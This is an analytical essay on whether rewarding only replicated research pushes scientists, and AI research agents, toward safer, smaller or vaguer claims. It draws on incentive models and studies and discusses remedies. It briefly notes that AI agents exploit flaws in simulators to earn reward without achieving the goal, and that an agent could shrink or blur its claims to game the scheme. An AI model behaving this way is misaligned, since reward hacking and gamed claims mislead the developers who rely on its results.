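Rewards for results can discourage risk even without a replication requirement. Gross and Bergstrom (2024), in *Rationalizing risk aversion in science*, model a community that sees what its scientists publish but not how hard they work or how risky their projects are. When a project produces nothing, the community can't tell whether the project was risky or the scientist was lazy. To encourage effort, it has to reward a publishable result more than a failure, and that difference penalises scientists who take risks.

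In one numerical example, a project with risk r fails with probability r even at full effort, and a success is worth r on average. The expected value is r(1 − r), which is highest, at 0.25, when half of all projects fail. Scientists dislike risking their income, so the reward system they would choose yields an expected value of only about 0.20. A planner who cared mainly about discoveries could reach 0.25 by giving very large rewards for the biggest ones, but the scientists would be worse off.

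The same equations show when a replication requirement makes this worse. If pay is proportional to the value of the result, scientists choose a risk of one third. Requiring replication does not change that choice if risky and safe findings are equally likely to pass. But if risky findings are harder to repeat, though just as true, and their chance of passing is also 1 − r, scientists choose a risk of one fifth, and the expected value of their work falls from 0.22 to 0.16.

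Gross and Bergstrom assume that all scientists are alike and that each has a single project. Real researchers can combine a risky project with several safe ones, which should make them bolder than the model predicts.

In *Motivating Innovation*, Manso (2011) asks how to pay someone to try a new method that will probably fail. His model has two periods. Suppose the usual method works 50% of the time, and one success with the new method would raise its estimated success rate to 80%. Someone paid for every success should try the new method if its initial chance of success is at least 38%. If they would be fired for failing in the first period, the threshold rises to 42%. If they are paid only for successes in the second period, they lose no pay by trying the new method in the first, so trying it is always worthwhile.

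Manso concludes that the best pay scheme for innovation tolerates or even rewards early failure and pays for long-term success. The scheme also needs job security and prompt feedback. A reward that depends on replication fits this description only partly. It pays for results that last, but a stake punishes failure and slow replication delays feedback.

Ederer and Manso (2013), in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, tested the theory with 379 people, most of whom ran a simulated lemonade stand for 20 periods. A letter from the previous manager recommended a decent strategy in the business district. The best strategy was in the school district and needed a different recipe and price. The table shows how many people in each group ended in the best location:

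| How the experimenters paid them | Ended in the best location |
|---|---|
| Half of all profits | 40% |
| A fixed wage | 60% |
| Half of the profits from the last ten periods only | 80% |
| The same, but poor early profits ended the experiment | 45% |
| The same threat, with a payment if it ended early | 65% |

Late rewards therefore need not discourage exploration. In the experiment, the threat of losing everything after a bad start discouraged it, and a researcher whose contract ends before the replication result arrives is in a similar position. However, the experiment took about an hour and participants saw their profits after every period, so it did not test the effect of waiting two years to learn whether an idea had worked.

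### How claims could change

Researchers can drift without leaving their field by changing what they claim, for example by making smaller claims. Suppose the claim that method A wins has an 80% chance of passing a replication on each of three benchmarks. A single claim that A wins on all three passes only about half the time, so it earns about 0.5 rewards on average, while three separate claims earn 2.4.

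Vague claims are also more likely to be confirmed. In the earlier example, where A's true advantage is 0.5 points, a replication with 23 runs per method has an 80% chance of confirming that A is better, but only a 40% chance of confirming that A is better by at least 0.2 points. Leaving out the size of the gain therefore doubles the claimant's chance of earning the reward.

Large effects take fewer participants to replicate. A replicator needs about 85 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3, but about 780 for a correlation of 0.1. The safest claim for a researcher to make is a variation on a large, well-known effect, which will almost certainly replicate but teach people very little.

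In machine learning, this drift means staying with familiar benchmarks, for which replicators already have the data and code. A new benchmark might reveal a weakness in every current method, but replicators would have to set it up before they could check the claim. AI agents may need little encouragement to choose safe claims, because their work already tends to be less novel than people's.

Some researchers currently have the opposite incentive. Akrap, Bordelon and colleagues (2026), in *Report on reproducibility in condensed matter physics*, observe that a result can be worth more because other groups find it hard to replicate. The only laboratory that can make a material has a reason to keep the details to itself. Akrap and colleagues add that studies in this field are often expensive, use custom-built equipment and rely on samples that differ in subtle ways.

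Withholding credit would give that laboratory a reason to publish its full method and share its samples, which would make the claim cheaper to replicate but no less ambitious. An escrow should be designed to encourage this kind of drift without also pushing the laboratory towards easier materials.

### What researchers have measured

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) provides the best field evidence that funding terms affect the choice of topic. It compares life scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), which tolerates early failure and judges people over a long period, with similarly accomplished scientists on grants from the US National Institutes of Health, which had shorter review cycles and less tolerance for failure. The HHMI scientists produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate, and their topics changed in ways that suggest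 they were exploring new lines of research.

HHMI picks people it expects to do well, and statistical adjustment may not fully remove that advantage. HHMI also gives them unusual freedom, so the length of the funding may not be what mattered most. The comparison supports the third premise, but it does not measure the drift because neither funder withheld credit until claims were replicated.

Scientists also seem to be cautious already. Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013), in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, found that scientists pass up most opportunities for risky, high-impact work, though they take more risks than they would if they only wanted citations. Novel strategies were more common in the most cited papers and in papers by winners of 137 prizes in biomedicine and chemistry. A replication requirement could make scientists more cautious, but these data cannot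 show by how much.

Part of the present caution may come from reviewers. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment that assigned proposals to evaluators at random and found that highly novel ones got lower scores. It also cites a study of 139 Austrian grant proposals, in which human reviewers were more likely to select those that people rated as novel, but GPT-4o was not. A replicator with a fixed verdict rule only has to check whether the result appears again, and does not have to like the idea. Replication could therefore be fairer than peer review to work that is novel but cheap to test.

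The rest of the case for drift is theoretical. Liu and colleagues model authors who choose between exploring and writing whatever reviewers will accept, and reviewers who choose between careful and superficial assessment. When most reviewers are careful, authors do better by exploring, and there are few enough weak papers for careful review to remain manageable. When most reviewers are superficial, neither authors nor reviewers gain by changing alone. The same rules can therefore lead to either outcome, depending on where the field starts. The numbers in the model are illustrative and are not forecasts for any particular conference.

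Claimants and replicators could get stuck in a similar way. If most claims are about a few benchmarks, replicators will build tools for those benchmarks, which makes the next claim about them even easier to check. Temporary support for slower replications would have a lasting effect only if it were large enough to establish replicators and tools in the neglected fields.

There is reasonable evidence that researchers respond to the terms of their funding, but much less about how they would respond to this rule, so the size of the drift is a guess. Whoever runs an escrow could measure it by introducing the rule in some fields before others and comparing the cost, size and novelty of the claims that people submit.

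### Paying more for difficult or surprising claims

Larger rewards for claims that are hard to replicate could counter this drift, but equalizing average income would not be enough for a risk-averse claimant. In the earlier example, multiplying the reward for the two-year study by 3.6 would make its average income equal to that of the benchmark results, but the study would still have a 76% chance of earning nothing. A claimant with no other income and the attitude to risk in Gross and Bergstrom's example would value it only about a quarter as much as the benchmark results. The reward would have to be about 15 times its original size for that person to be indifferent between the two.

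O'Connor (2019), in *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science*, simulated communities in which labs either take risks or play safe, and successful labs spread. The larger the payoff for a risky success, the more often risk-taking took over. O'Connor sees an obvious difficulty with using this as a policy, because someone has to identify the high-risk, high-reward science first. Claimants would describe routine work as daring. If the bonus depended on the cost of replication, they would also have a reason to design needlessly expensive experiments.

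Rewarding surprise can also encourage nonsensical claims. Suppose the normal reward is divided by the predicted chance of passing, so a claim with a 5% chance earns 20 times the normal amount if it passes. A false claim still passes about 5% of the time by luck. A nonsensical claim would therefore earn as much on average as a sound one, for far less work.

A stake fixes this if the escrow treats the claim as a bet at fair odds. If s is the predicted chance of passing, a claimant who stakes 1 unit wins (1 − s)/s if the claim passes and loses the unit if it fails. A claimant whose real chance is q earns on average

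q(1 − s)/s − (1 − q) = (q − s)/s

With a prediction of 30% and a real chance of 60%, the average net reward is 1 unit. If the prediction equals the real chance, the average is zero. Nonsense loses units unless the predictor overrates it, and someone who correctly contradicts the experts earns a high reward. But the rule gives no reward for confirming something important that everyone expected, so it works better as a bonus than as the whole reward. It also needs better predictions than the automated systems described earlier could make.

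### Paying for the expensive replications

A funder could instead pay for replications that nobody would otherwise run. Akrap and colleagues recommend that funding agencies consider this, and *The Division of Replication Labor* (2022) argues that someone needs explicit responsibility and rewards for replication, since nobody now has either. If the funder of the two-year study guaranteed a replication, and replicators also checked every benchmark result, the advantage of the benchmark results would fall from 3.6 to 1.2, and paying interest during the wait would remove the rest.

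The guarantee is expensive. If a replication costs half as much as the original study, the same budget pays for a third fewer original studies. A funder can save money by replicating only some of them, because drift depends on how much the chance of replication differs between quick and slow claims, not on how high it is. If both had a 30% chance, the ratio would still be 1.2.

Giving claims equal chances of being checked conflicts with the earlier rule of ranking checks by the loss they prevent per unit of cost, because that rule favours cheap checks. A separate budget for slow fields would be a reasonable compromise. The funder could rank claims by priority within each budget and use the earlier default rules for any left unchecked.

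### Keeping some credit outside the scheme

A third remedy, based on Holmstrom and Milgrom's fixed wage, is to make part of a researcher's income independent of replication. If half the reward in the example came on completion, the benchmark results would earn about 1.4 times as much as the study. But paying on completion would favour careless labs, as the earlier instalments did. A salary is safer if the researcher cares enough about the work to do it without a bonus.

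Registered Reports also give credit before anyone knows the result. Gross and Bergstrom think the format could make risky research more attractive by protecting researchers from the consequences of null results. They also warn that scientists would need their colleagues' approval at the planning stage, which could discourage anyone whose hunch departs from the mainstream. Registered Reports would help clinical trials and surveys more than theoretical work.

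Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that an employer should give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, with stronger incentives for the first. A research institute could reward teams that work on benchmarks only after their claims are replicated, and employ other researchers on long contracts like HHMI's. This seems better than giving everyone the same moderate incentive, though the institute would have to choose the second group by their past work and accept that some would produce little.

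Developers can prevent this drift more easily in AI agents, because they can assign the topics. If they reserve 30% of the computing budget for slow questions, the agent cannot move it to quick ones. They can also compare each attempt only with others on the same topic, as GRPO does within a group. An easy topic then gives no advantage, because every attempt in the group benefits equally. The agent could still make its claims smaller or vaguer, so the developer would need to specify the claim as well as the topic.

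### When nobody can repeat the work

Some claims cannot be replicated at any price. Nobody can rerun a disease outbreak, and it may be decades before another machine can test a result from the Large Hadron Collider. A scheme that rewards only replicated claims would drive researchers away from such work.

An escrow could accept other evidence for these claims. Several teams could analyse the raw data independently, or the claimant could predict something not yet observed, such as how the next outbreak will spread. For a rare material, a second laboratory could measure the same sample before anyone tries to make another sample. That would test the measurement, but not whether the effect appears in other samples.

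These substitutes have weaknesses. Akrap and colleagues caution that two studies using very different techniques are not replications of each other, and that their agreement may reflect confirmation bias. Tomašev and colleagues point out that observational data alone establish correlation, not causation. They would use simulations to filter claims but not to replace experiments, partly because AI agents are good at finding flaws in a simulator that let them earn the reward without achieving the goal.

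The escrow should therefore pay less for weaker evidence, but enough to keep people working on the question. Its administrators should also decide whether replication is possible before the study begins. Otherwise, claimants with doubtful results would have a reason to use up the only sample.
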